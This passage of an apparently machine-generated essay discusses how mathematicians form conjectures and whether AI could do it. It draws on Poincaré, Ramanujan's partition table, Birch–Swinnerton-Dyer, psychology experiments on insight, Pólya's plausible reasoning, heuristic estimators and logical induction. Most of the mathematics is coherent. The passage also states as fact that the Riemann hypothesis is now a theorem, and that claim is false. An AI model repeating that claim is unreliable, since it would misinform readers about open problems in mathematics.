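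Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians agree on whether the goal is human understanding or new truths. People who mainly want new or useful truths might be happy to let machines choose the conjectures. This is compatible with Braverman's claim, because people would still be deciding to hand over that choice.

Human purposes also only partly determine which conjectures are worth making. Once number theorists decide they want to understand how the primes are distributed, which conjecture would help them most is a factual question, and a machine might answer it better than they can. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers formulas that might serve as universal, objective measures of a theorem's importance. Such a formula could not make anyone care about a theorem, but if it worked,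 people might need to choose only the broad aims.

The argument from human purposes is therefore a poor defence of the separation claim, which is about what people and machines can do. People would be entitled to decide what matters to them even if they were terrible at making conjectures. So even if only people can decide what people value, it doesn't follow that AI can't choose good conjectures.

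### Where the four views disagree

The other disagreements depend on questions of fact. If people arrive at conjectures mostly by calculating examples and recognising familiar patterns, that supports Simon's account of intuition and gives less reason to think that they use an ability no machine could have. It also matters how often experts are wrong about unproved statements they feel sure of, and whether they do better where they have had more feedback, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. If a language model had made a good conjecture that needed a new kind of concept, without a person supplying the idea, that would be strong evidence against what Zahavy and Gangloff claim. The claim that machines lack taste depends on how many machine conjectures mathematicians find worth pursuing, compared with how many conjectures by mathematicians. If people do have an advantage, it matters whether it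 shrinks as models improve, since Penrose expected some difference to remain between people and any possible computer, while Gowers expects the one he noticed to disappear soon.

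## How mathematicians arrive at conjectures

In 1880 the mathematician Henri Poincaré was studying a kind of function that he later named Fuchsian. Such a function keeps its value when certain transformations move the points of a disc, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when you add 360 degrees. In his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré recalled that he first spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had constructed a class of them.

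Some time later, on a geological excursion, he was stepping onto a horse-drawn bus in Coutances when he suddenly realised that his transformations were the same as those of hyperbolic geometry, a kind of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check this and went on with a conversation, but he felt completely certain. He verified it when he got home.

Poincaré's idea on the bus was a conjecture because it was precise and he believed it before he had proved it. His first guess in the same story, that the functions did not exist, was wrong, and he worked on it for two weeks. Stories like this still make people suspect that mathematicians have a special faculty.

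### What mathematicians report about their own discoveries

Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind forms huge numbers of combinations of ideas, more or less automatically, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He doubted that anything mechanical could do the filtering, because mathematicians feel the rules but can't state them. His doubt was reasonable in 1908, but like Dreyfus's objection to Simon, it has less force against neural networks.

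He also considered that rest may have simply refreshed his mind. In a passage that The Marginalian (2013) reprints, he describes putting a hard problem aside, coming back to it, getting nowhere for half an hour and then suddenly finding the decisive idea. He thought unconscious work was a more likely explanation than rest, but people cannot observe their own unconscious work, so his experience could not settle the matter.

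Jacques Hadamard, one of the two mathematicians who proved Gauss's conjecture about the primes, gave a general account of mathematical discovery in *An Essay on the Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* lists the stages he described as preparation, incubation (leaving the problem alone), illumination and verification. He collected his evidence informally, by asking eminent people such as Albert Einstein and George Pólya how they worked.

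Hadamard knew of an earlier and larger survey, which a Swiss mathematical journal had begun publishing in 1902 and which eventually had about 30 questions. According to Liljedahl, Hadamard's main complaint was that it had no questions about failures. He also thought that only first-rate mathematicians would dare to talk about their failures. He admitted that he himself had missed two important theorems that followed almost immediately from his doctoral thesis.

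Edmond Maillet asked mathematicians whether they solved problems in dreams. Hadamard found only one remarkable case among the replies, reported by the American mathematician Leonard Dickson. Dickson's mother and her sister, rivals in geometry at school, spent a whole evening failing to solve a problem. That night his mother dreamed the solution and recited it aloud in her sleep. Her sister wrote it down and was the only one who had the answer in class the next morning.

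In the early 2000s, Peter Liljedahl of Simon Fraser University asked prominent mathematicians some of Hadamard's questions again. Five Fields Medal winners replied. The university's *eureka mathematicians find solutions in unexpected places* (2004) reports that they described their moments of discovery vividly but often left out the mathematics, and that the ideas were usually "not that significant". The intensity of the experience is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the idea. The mathematicians also attributed much of their success to chance.

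These surveys asked famous people, whose ideas had been unusually good. Burton, in *Why is Intuition so Important to Mathematicians but Missing from Mathematics Education?*, drew on interviews with 70 working research mathematicians, half of them women. Most thought that something they called intuition, insight or occasionally instinct was necessary for their work, so the experience is not confined to geniuses.

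Such reports are good evidence that ideas often seem to arrive suddenly, usually after long effort. We cannot estimate from them how often sudden ideas are right, because people remember and retell the ones that worked. Poincaré himself warned that people sometimes feel certain of ideas that are wrong. He may also have misremembered, since he was describing events from 28 years earlier. The historian Jeremy Gray found papers that Poincaré had submitted to a prize competition in 1880, which confirm that he knew of the link with non-Euclidean geometry by that summer but don't mention the bus.

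The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *mathematical intuition what is it* (2010) that his intuition about groups was so bad that he had started to assume any theorem about finite groups that seemed reasonable to him was probably false. He had just published a conjecture about them, and Colin Reid, a group theorist, disproved it within minutes. Lipton was an accomplished researcher in his own field, so if mathematical intuition were a general faculty, we would expect his to work better on groups. His experience fits better with Simon's account of intuition, although one person's joke at his own expense is not much evidence.

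### Ramanujan and the partition table

Srinivasa Ramanujan seems the best example of someone with a special faculty for guessing mathematical truths. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent G. H. Hardy pages of remarkable formulas, almost all without proof. Friends recalled him saying that the goddess Namagiri gave him formulas in dreams.

Ordinary circumstances help explain why Ramanujan's results look as if they came from nowhere. As a teenager he studied a book that listed about five thousand theorems with very little proof, and he copied its style. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate, wiped it clean and wrote down only the results. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades editing Ramanujan's notebooks, found very few serious errors among more than three thousand entries, but thought Ramanujan had derived most of them in some way rather than guessed them.

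In one case, Ramanujan explained how he reached a conjecture. A partition of a number is a way to write it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring the order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Mathematicians write this as p(4) = 5. Percy MacMahon, a retired artillery major, had calculated p(n) by hand for every n up to 200, so that Hardy and Ramanujan could test a formula for it. Ramanujan wrote in 1919 that he noticed some curious properties while studying MacMahon's table. The beginning of it, in rows of five, looks like this:

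| n | p(n) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 to 9 | 7, 11, 15, 22, 30 |
| 10 to 14 | 42, 56, 77, 101, 135 |
| 15 to 19 | 176, 231, 297, 385, 490 |
| 20 to 24 | 627, 792, 1002, 1255, 1575 |

The last number in every row is a multiple of 5. Taking every seventh value from p(5) gives 7, 77, 490 and 2,436, all multiples of 7, and taking every eleventh value from p(6) gives 11, 297 and 3,718, all multiples of 11.

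All 40 values in MacMahon's table that should be multiples of 5 under the first pattern are multiples of 5. If the remainders were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10²⁸. Ramanujan soon proved the patterns for 5 and 7.

He also made a much bolder conjecture about any number δ with no prime factors other than 5, 7 and 11. If 24λ leaves remainder 1 when divided by δ, he conjectured, then p(λ), p(λ + δ), p(λ + 2δ) and so on are all multiples of δ. For δ = 5 we can take λ = 4, since 24 × 4 = 96 leaves remainder 1, and we get the last column of the table again.

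The number 24 is hard to spot in a column of figures, but Ramanujan had a reason to think of it, because his formula with Hardy for p(n) contains the quantity n − 1/24. So he combined a pattern in the data with a quantity he knew from his earlier work.

There was far less evidence for the general statement. For δ = 125 the table contains only one relevant value, p(99), and for δ = 121 only p(116). Both fit, but p(99) was already known to be a multiple of 25, so it had a 1 in 5 chance of being a multiple of 125 by luck. Ramanujan had no data for δ = 343, the third power of 7, because the first relevant value is p(243), beyond the end of the table. He did have data for the lower powers. Hansraj Gupta later extended the table, and in 1934 Sarvadaman Chowla noticed that p(243) is 133,978,259,344,888, which is a multiple of 49 but not of 343, so the conjecture was false.

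It was still an excellent conjecture. In 1938, G. N. Watson proved it for powers of 5 and proved a corrected version for powers of 7. A. O. L. Atkin proved it for powers of 11 in 1967.

Ramanujan was less successful with primes. In a letter to Hardy he claimed to have a function that differed from the number of primes below x by zero or some small value, even as x became infinite. His function was essentially the smooth part of Riemann's formula, without the waves that come from the zeros of the zeta function. It is very accurate for numbers small enough to check by hand, and at one million it is only 29 too high, but the error grows without limit. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory was "what the theory might be if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros".

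He also claimed that primes of the form 4n − 1, such as 3, 7 and 11, outnumber primes of the form 4n + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17, by an ever-growing margin. A table of primes would have encouraged this belief, because the 4n + 1 primes do not take the lead until 26,861. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the lead changes infinitely often.

Small numbers were a better guide to large ones for Ramanujan's claims about partitions than for his claims about primes. The pattern in the remainders of partition numbers appears in small cases, whereas irregularities in the primes can stay hidden until the numbers are very large. Ramanujan did not know the theory of complex functions, from which he could have learned that the zeros of the zeta function mattered. His intuition seems to have depended on the examples and theory he had learned, as Simon would expect, and it failed where these were misleading.

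### Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer at the computer

Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reached their conjecture around 1960 with the help of EDSAC 2, a computer at Cambridge. It concerns elliptic curves, the kind of curve Frey used in his work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some elliptic curves have infinitely many rational points (points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions), and others have only a few. For example, the curve y² = x³ − x has only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The curve y² = x³ − 17x contains (−1, 4) and (−4, 2). A line through these two points meets the curve again at (49/9, 224/27), and one can continue in this way forever. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to produce all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The rank is 0 for the first curve and 2 for the second, but it is very hard to calculate in general.

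Counting solutions is much easier using only remainders after division by a prime p. This count, written Np, includes one extra "point at infinity" that every elliptic curve has, and on average it is about p. Most rational points also give a solution in remainders, so curves with many rational points might have slightly larger counts. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had another reason to hope for this, because Siegel had proved a similar connection for equations of degree two.

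They therefore multiplied together the ratios Np/p for more and more primes. A small calculation for the two curves above shows the kind of effect they were looking for. It omits 2 and 17, which behave differently, and primes such as 3, 7 and 11, where both curves have the same count.

| Prime p | Np for y² = x³ − x | Product so far | Np for y² = x³ − 17x | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.60 | 10 | 2.00 |
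| 13 | 8 | 0.98 | 20 | 3.08 |
| 29 | 40 | 1.36 | 34 | 3.61 |
| 37 | 40 | 1.47 | 50 | 4.87 |
| 41 | 32 | 1.15 | 50 | 5.95 |

The product hovers near 1 for the curve of rank 0 and climbs for the curve of rank 2. Five primes prove nothing, but the computer could handle many more primes and many more curves. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured that the product over all primes up to x grows like

C (log x)ʳ

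where r is the rank and C is a constant that depends on the curve. If you plot the logarithm of the product against log log x, the points should therefore lie near a straight line whose slope is the rank.

The plots wobbled a lot, and J. W. S. Cassels, who had supervised Birch's doctorate, was sceptical at first. More calculations helped to persuade people. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer restated the conjecture using a function similar to Riemann's zeta function. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

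People, not the computer, chose to multiply the ratios, because of an analogy with a theorem they knew, and then found the pattern in the results. Analogy and calculation were both necessary, as they were for Ramanujan's general conjecture about partitions. Riemann also calculated some zeros before he called his hypothesis very probable.

These cases may overstate the role of calculation, because calculation leaves written records that historians can find. A mathematician who thinks of an analogy while walking leaves no record, except perhaps a story told decades later. So the documents show that some of the most admired conjectures came from ordinary calculation, but not that all of them did.

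### Experiments on sudden solutions

Psychologists have tried to study flashes of insight as they happen, mostly with puzzles. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked whether people can feel a solution coming. In their second experiment, students worked on riddles and school algebra problems and marked every 15 seconds how close they felt to the answer, on a line from cold to hot. In one riddle, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs to escape from a tower. He divides it in half, ties the halves together and climbs down safely. (He split it lengthwise.)

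People's ratings tended to rise gradually on algebra problems but stay low on riddles until just before the answer. Among the 39 students with usable ratings, the algebra problem showed the steeper rise in about two out of three comparisons with a riddle. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every algebra problem showed a steeper rise than every riddle. An experiment with 19 people and different puzzles gave a correlation of 0.26.

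The students were also bad at predicting which riddles they would solve. The correlation between their predictions and their results was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for the riddles, which is indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the riddles but solved 34%.

This casts some doubt on the idea that people can reliably sense when they are making progress, an ability Gowers thought language models lack. People seem to have this sense on problems they can solve step by step, but the students had little or none of it on problems that needed a new way of seeing the question. However, Gowers was writing about experts in their own field, and the students had no special training in riddles.

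Later work is less clear. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* asked people to work out how magic tricks were done and let them say whether each solution had come by insight. They reported insight in 29% of 971 trials. The feeling of getting closer to a solution did not differ between solutions that came by insight and those that did not. Solutions by insight were more often correct, but when they were wrong, people were more likely to repeat the mistake in a later test.

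Other experiments test incubation, the benefit of setting a problem aside for a while. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of 117 studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* reports that the average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so about 58% of the time, a random person who took a break would do better than a random person who worked straight through. The benefit was larger after longer preparation, and larger for tasks with many possible answers than for riddles with one. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered 52 studies and found a larger effect of 0.39.

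Poincaré was right that breaks help, at least modestly, but it is much less certain that they help because the unconscious mind keeps working. As *Creativity* points out, breaks might also help people relax or forget a wrong approach. Forgetting is partly supported by Liu and colleagues' finding that breaks helped most when the problem had come with misleading clues. Sio and Ormerod found that for word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest, which would be surprising if breaks worked by letting people relax.

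If breaks help people mainly by letting them forget a bad start, then breaks give people no advantage over machines. A user can restart a language model on the same problem with no memory of its earlier attempt.

Sudden answers tend to be more accurate than ones people work out. Carola Salvi and colleagues found this in 2016 for four kinds of puzzle, including anagrams and incomplete line drawings, according to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a separate test of more than 400 people, using puzzles like the one with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Answers that people said came by insight were right 63% of the time on average, compared with 38% for answers they said they had worked out. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

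Salvi and colleagues suggested that an insight appears only once the unconscious work is complete, whereas people who reason step by step may run out of time and guess. The difference in accuracy would then be partly a result of time limits. People also report the feeling of insight after they have the answer, and an answer may feel more like an insight simply because it obviously fits. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found that the feeling was associated with correct answers even on problems meant to need no insight, but could not determine whether it reflected a different way of thinking or was just a by-product of being right.

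The 63% figure doesn't apply to conjectures, because they can be much harder to check. As soon as you think of "sky", you can check it against all three words. Poincaré could not check his idea on the bus, and nobody has been able to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years.

### Mathematicians in the scanner and at the blackboard

Few experiments have tested professional mathematicians. Of these, *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) comes closest to measuring how well they judge truth by intuition. Amalric and Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 mathematicians and 15 equally educated people from other fields. Each person heard short statements, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless.

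The mathematicians judged about 63% of the mathematical statements correctly, compared with 37% for the other group and 33% expected from guessing. Much of their success came from recognising nonsense, which they did very well. They were much weaker at telling true statements from false ones, with a d′ of 0.78, where 0 means pure guessing. A person with that score and no bias towards either answer would be right about 65% of the time when choosing between true and false. The other group's d′ was 0.38, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

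Afterwards the participants rated how far they had relied on intuition or on something more like a proof. The mathematicians did slightly worse on statements where they had relied on intuition, with a correlation of −0.11. They probably fell back on intuition when a statement was hard, so the correlation doesn't show that intuition harmed them. Four seconds is very little time, but these were experts judging statements that mathematicians had already settled, and they did only moderately better than chance.

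The brain scans showed that advanced mathematics used areas on both sides of the brain that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, and hardly used the areas for language. Einstein had likewise told Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* found a similar network in children aged 5 to 8 who were listening to mathematical statements. So mathematicians seem to use brain areas that nearly everybody has and uses for numbers, which is some evidence against a rare extra faculty. The scans don't show whether training changed those areas. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that finding out would require teaching advanced mathematics to beginners.

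The same scans are weak evidence that a system trained on language lacks what mathematics needs, because we can infer little about what other systems can do from where an ability is located in the human brain. Language models learned mathematics largely from text, and they now prove theorems.

For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights* (2025), Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues filmed six mathematicians working alone at a blackboard in their own departments. Each tried to prove two statements from the Putnam competition, where the median undergraduate score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. One person noted every time a mathematician's attention moved from one diagram or formula to another, and a second noted every exclamation such as "aha" or "oh, I see". The mathematicians made 24 such exclamations in about four hours.

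The researchers measured how surprising each movement was, using

h = −log₂ P

where P is the probability of the movement, estimated from what the mathematician had done in the previous minute. A movement with a probability of 50% scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 12.5% scores 3 bits. One mathematician kept looking from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers beside it. About thirty seconds before an insight, she looked instead from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, which scored 3.16 bits.

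The average score was 1.23 bits shortly before an insight and 1.07 at other times. The rise began more than two minutes before the exclamation. The difference is small, roughly that between movements with probabilities of 43% and 48%. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the movements 500 times, a rise that large appeared before insights only about 3% of the time. The study needs repeating because it had only six participants.

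Poincaré wrote that his idea came to him "without anything in my former thoughts seeming to have paved the way". The mathematicians at the blackboard might have said the same, but the film shows that they had started to connect things differently before they noticed an idea. People report only the part of the process they are aware of, which helps explain why insight sounds so mysterious in their accounts. The film doesn't show what caused the insights. Scientific American notes that an idea may already have been forming, or the mathematicians may have become frustrated and deliberately looked for new connections. In the second case, the insight would have come from an ordinary search.

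### What the evidence leaves out

None of these experiments asked anyone to make a conjecture. The psychologists gave people riddles, word puzzles and algebra. Amalric and Dehaene asked people whether finished statements were true. The mathematicians at the blackboard had to prove statements that someone else had proposed. Some of these mathematicians' insights were probably guesses about intermediate statements, so the blackboard study comes closest to observing conjectures, but the researchers recorded only when the insights happened, not whether they were correct.

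As a result, there is no measured human success rate to compare with a machine's. Anyone who says that people are better than machines at conjecturing has to rely mostly on famous successes. Hadamard objected to the same reliance on successes in the surveys of his day.

This record does little to support the stronger claim that people have a faculty which machines cannot have. The conjectures whose origins we know came from tables of numbers, analogies with known theorems and years of practice. Computers can produce the numbers, and language models can at least attempt the analogies. Poincaré's experience on the bus remains unexplained, but his best theory was that the mind combines known ideas and filters the results. The Tabatabaeian study quotes his view that the most valuable combinations join facts "long known, but wrongly believed to be strangers to one another". If he was right, Gangloff's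 complaint about recombination would apply to Poincaré too.

The evidence is also too thin to show that people and machines are equally good at forming conjectures. Mathematicians may filter their ideas much better than any present system does, and a few well-documented cases and some experiments on puzzles would not reveal it. A shared method doesn't guarantee equal results either. Ramanujan and MacMahon had the same table, and as far as anyone knows only Ramanujan noticed the pattern.

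## Belief without proof, and how often it is wrong

George Pólya, one of the people Hadamard asked about their working methods, published a two-volume textbook on guessing in 1954. *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* describes patterns of inference that make a statement more or less credible without proving it. Mathematicians had long used these patterns, but Pólya wrote them down, which raises the question of whether a machine could follow them.

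### Pólya's patterns

Suppose a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true. This doesn't prove A, because B might be true for some other reason. According to Pólya, A becomes much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, and only slightly more credible if B was likely anyway. Confirming a consequence unlike any checked before adds more credibility than confirming another of the same kind. A conjecture also becomes more credible when a similar statement turns out to be true, and less credible when a statement that would have implied it turns out to be false.

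Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains the main pattern with Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. If A implies B, then the probability of A once you know B is

P(A | B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose P(A) starts at 50%. If B had only a 1% chance of being true without A, learning B raises P(A) to 99%. If B had a 90% chance without A, P(A) rises only to about 53%.

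This explains why mathematicians are not very impressed that Goldbach's conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A large even number has so many chances to be the sum of two primes that it would very probably be one even if the conjecture failed for some other number. Gowers thinks the convincing evidence is the number of ways each even number can be written as such a sum. If primes behave as though chosen at random, apart from obvious constraints such as not being even, then even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. This random model gives a precise estimate for every even number, and the true counts are very close to it. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the model were wrong, and if it is right, an exception to the conjecture is extremely unlikely.

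The case for the Riemann hypothesis was similar but weaker. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, had pointed out that mathematicians kept deriving consequences from it and later proving some of them without it. In 2023 Gowers put its probability at 90% or more, "very much as a non-expert". Andrew Odlyzko, who had calculated huge numbers of zeros of the zeta function, was much less sure. He thought the function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that a counterexample might lie far beyond the reach of any computer. The hypothesis is now a theorem, but this doesn't show that 90% was the right figure. Testing that would mean collecting many statements that mathematicians had rated at 90% and seeing whether about nine in ten were true.

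It may seem odd to give a probability to something that is already either true or false. Gowers suggests that such judgements are really about whether there is a *reason* for the statement to be true, since a surprising pattern rarely persists by luck. But a reason for a pattern to start can also be a reason for it to stop. If you calculate e raised to the power π√163, you get

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

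The decimal part of e^(π√163) begins with twelve nines, so anyone who stopped computing there would conclude that it is a whole number. Advanced number theory explains the run of nines and also implies that the run ends.

Bayes's rule is easy to program, but it is hard to supply the numbers it needs, above all the chance that B would be true without A.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Number theorists often get such numbers by treating the primes as random. One example is the number of twin primes below one million. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

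According to the theorem that Gauss first conjectured, about one in every ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, written "log" in earlier formulas. Near one million, ln n is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime. If each number n were prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of all the others, then n and n + 2 would both be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n from 2 to one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

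This is too low, because n and n + 2 are not independent. Two numbers chosen separately are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two numbers chosen separately both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2 the probability is only 1/3, since n has to leave remainder 2. This multiplies the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any larger prime p, the same reasoning gives the factor

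(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

These factors soon get very close to 1, so the estimate settles down.

| Corrected for divisibility by | New factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 6,250 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| all other primes | 0.966 in total | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169, so the estimate is only about 1% too high. The same method predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it doesn't prove this, because the prediction would fail if the primes had some further connection that the method leaves out.

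*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the same example and shows how badly the method can go wrong. The uncorrected calculation is almost identical for pairs n and n + 1 that are both prime, and it predicts infinitely many of them. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculation gave its prediction a probability of 100% because it accounts for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

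### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, wanted to turn this kind of argument into something a program could evaluate. The rule they start from is that if you know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, you should estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

and change the estimate if you find a connection. They call this the presumption of independence. It supports a remarkable number of conjectures. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without exact rules for such arguments, people can also find one for a false conclusion.

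Christiano and colleagues had in mind a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a statement and a set of arguments about it and return a probability. Lean confirms a statement only when given a complete proof, whereas this program would always give an estimate and revise it as new arguments came in. The estimate should be consistent with any proofs supplied, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change it. They listed six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all.

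Corrections cause much of the difficulty. Correcting the twin prime estimate for divisibility by 3 was clearly right. But if the program accepts any proven fact about the primes as a reason for a correction, somebody could choose facts that give whatever answer they want. Corrections matter even in very small problems. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Treating every component as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two components share an input.

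*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also found very little earlier work on formal rules for such arguments, although number theorists make these arguments all the time. Machines may still be able to make them, since neural networks can learn judgements that nobody has reduced to exact rules. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might eventually learn to be a good heuristic estimator. They wanted to understand what such a network would have learned.

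### A market in unproved statements

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) instead described a program that learns from experience how much to believe unproved statements. They imagined a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover works through all possible proofs, and the traders see its results as they come in.

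The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount of money. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. For example, suppose the market trades a long list of statements such as "this digit of π is a 7", about digits too far along for anyone to calculate in time. About one in ten is true, with no pattern that an efficient strategy could exploit. If the market kept pricing them at 30 cents, a trader could make money forever by selling shares in all of them. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, which matches the sensible 10% probability for a digit you know nothing about.

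Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can run such a market:

1. Each day the program considers more trading strategies from a list that eventually includes every efficient one.
2. It gives each strategy a limited budget and combines all their orders.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined traders could gain almost nothing that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.
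4. It publishes those prices, and the next day's proofs change what the traders' shares might be worth.

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when somebody found a proof, prices would measure whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true. The program therefore values a trader's shares in every scenario consistent with the proofs so far and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". In the long run, the price of a statement and the price of its negation add to $1, even if neither has a proof.

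The program could run on an ordinary computer given unlimited time and memory, but it would be useless for guessing in practice. It has to simulate more and more strategies and search an enormous number of possible prices, and a strategy that uses some number theory may be billions of places down the list. The guarantee also has no deadline. You could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days.

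A logical inductor also doesn't respond to arguments the way people do. Christiano and colleagues point out that showing it the calculation above would not raise the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture. Such calculations would affect its probabilities only after it had observed many of them making good predictions. Mathematicians arguably learned to trust them in the same way.

Logical induction shows that a machine can have sensible degrees of belief in statements it can't prove, so this ability isn't unique to people in principle, but it doesn't explain how to reach a good guess quickly.

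### Old conjectures that failed

People reach their guesses much sooner than a logical inductor would, and some of the best-known ones were wrong.

Gauss's estimate for the number of primes below x is what you get by adding up 1/ln n for every n up to x. It is too high at one million and at every other large x that anyone has checked, and mathematicians came to believe that it always would be. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the true count overtakes the estimate infinitely often. Riemann's formula explains why this takes so long. It contains a steady correction that keeps the true count below Gauss's estimate by about √x/ln x. The waves that come from the zeros are usually too weak to cancel this, but very occasionally enough of them peak together. Littlewood's proof did not say where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it must happen before

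10^(10^(10^34))

Later calculations found a place near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, still far beyond the reach of direct counting.

Pólya made a mistake of this kind himself. In 1919 he conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 6 = 2 × 3 has two). He had checked this up to about 1,500. Albert Ingham gave a reason to doubt it in 1942 by showing that it would force an unexpected relationship between the zeros of the zeta function. Brian Haselgrove disproved it in 1958, and the smallest counterexample turned out to be 906,150,257. The conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, so by Pólya's own rules its failure made the Riemann hypothesis slightly less credible. The rules gave the wrong indication in this case, as any reasoning short of proof can.

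In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that you need at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. It would follow that three fourth powers can't add up to a fourth power and that four fifth powers can't add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture for fourth powers in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest counterexample:

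95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

A heuristic argument could have given Euler reason to doubt his conjecture. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N. The sum of their fourth powers is usually around N⁴, and about one number in N³ of that size is a fourth power, ignoring constant factors. So each doubling of N should add roughly the same small number of new solutions, which would make solutions rare but infinite in number.

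The same heuristic argument, which was right about Euler's fourth powers, is wrong about Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³. There are about N² pairs of numbers up to N, and about one in N² numbers the size of a³ + b³ is a cube, so we would again expect infinitely many solutions, though rare ones. Christiano and colleagues estimate that about three should appear among numbers below a million, but there are none at any size. They trace the failure to a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

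The beliefs about Gauss's estimate and Pólya's conjecture rested mainly on evidence from small numbers, which also misled Ramanujan about primes. More recent mathematicians know these stories and are wary of such evidence. In 2026, AI systems helped refute two famous conjectures that had other kinds of support.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at that distance. Some longer distances occur more often in the same grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², most points in a large grid have 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances.

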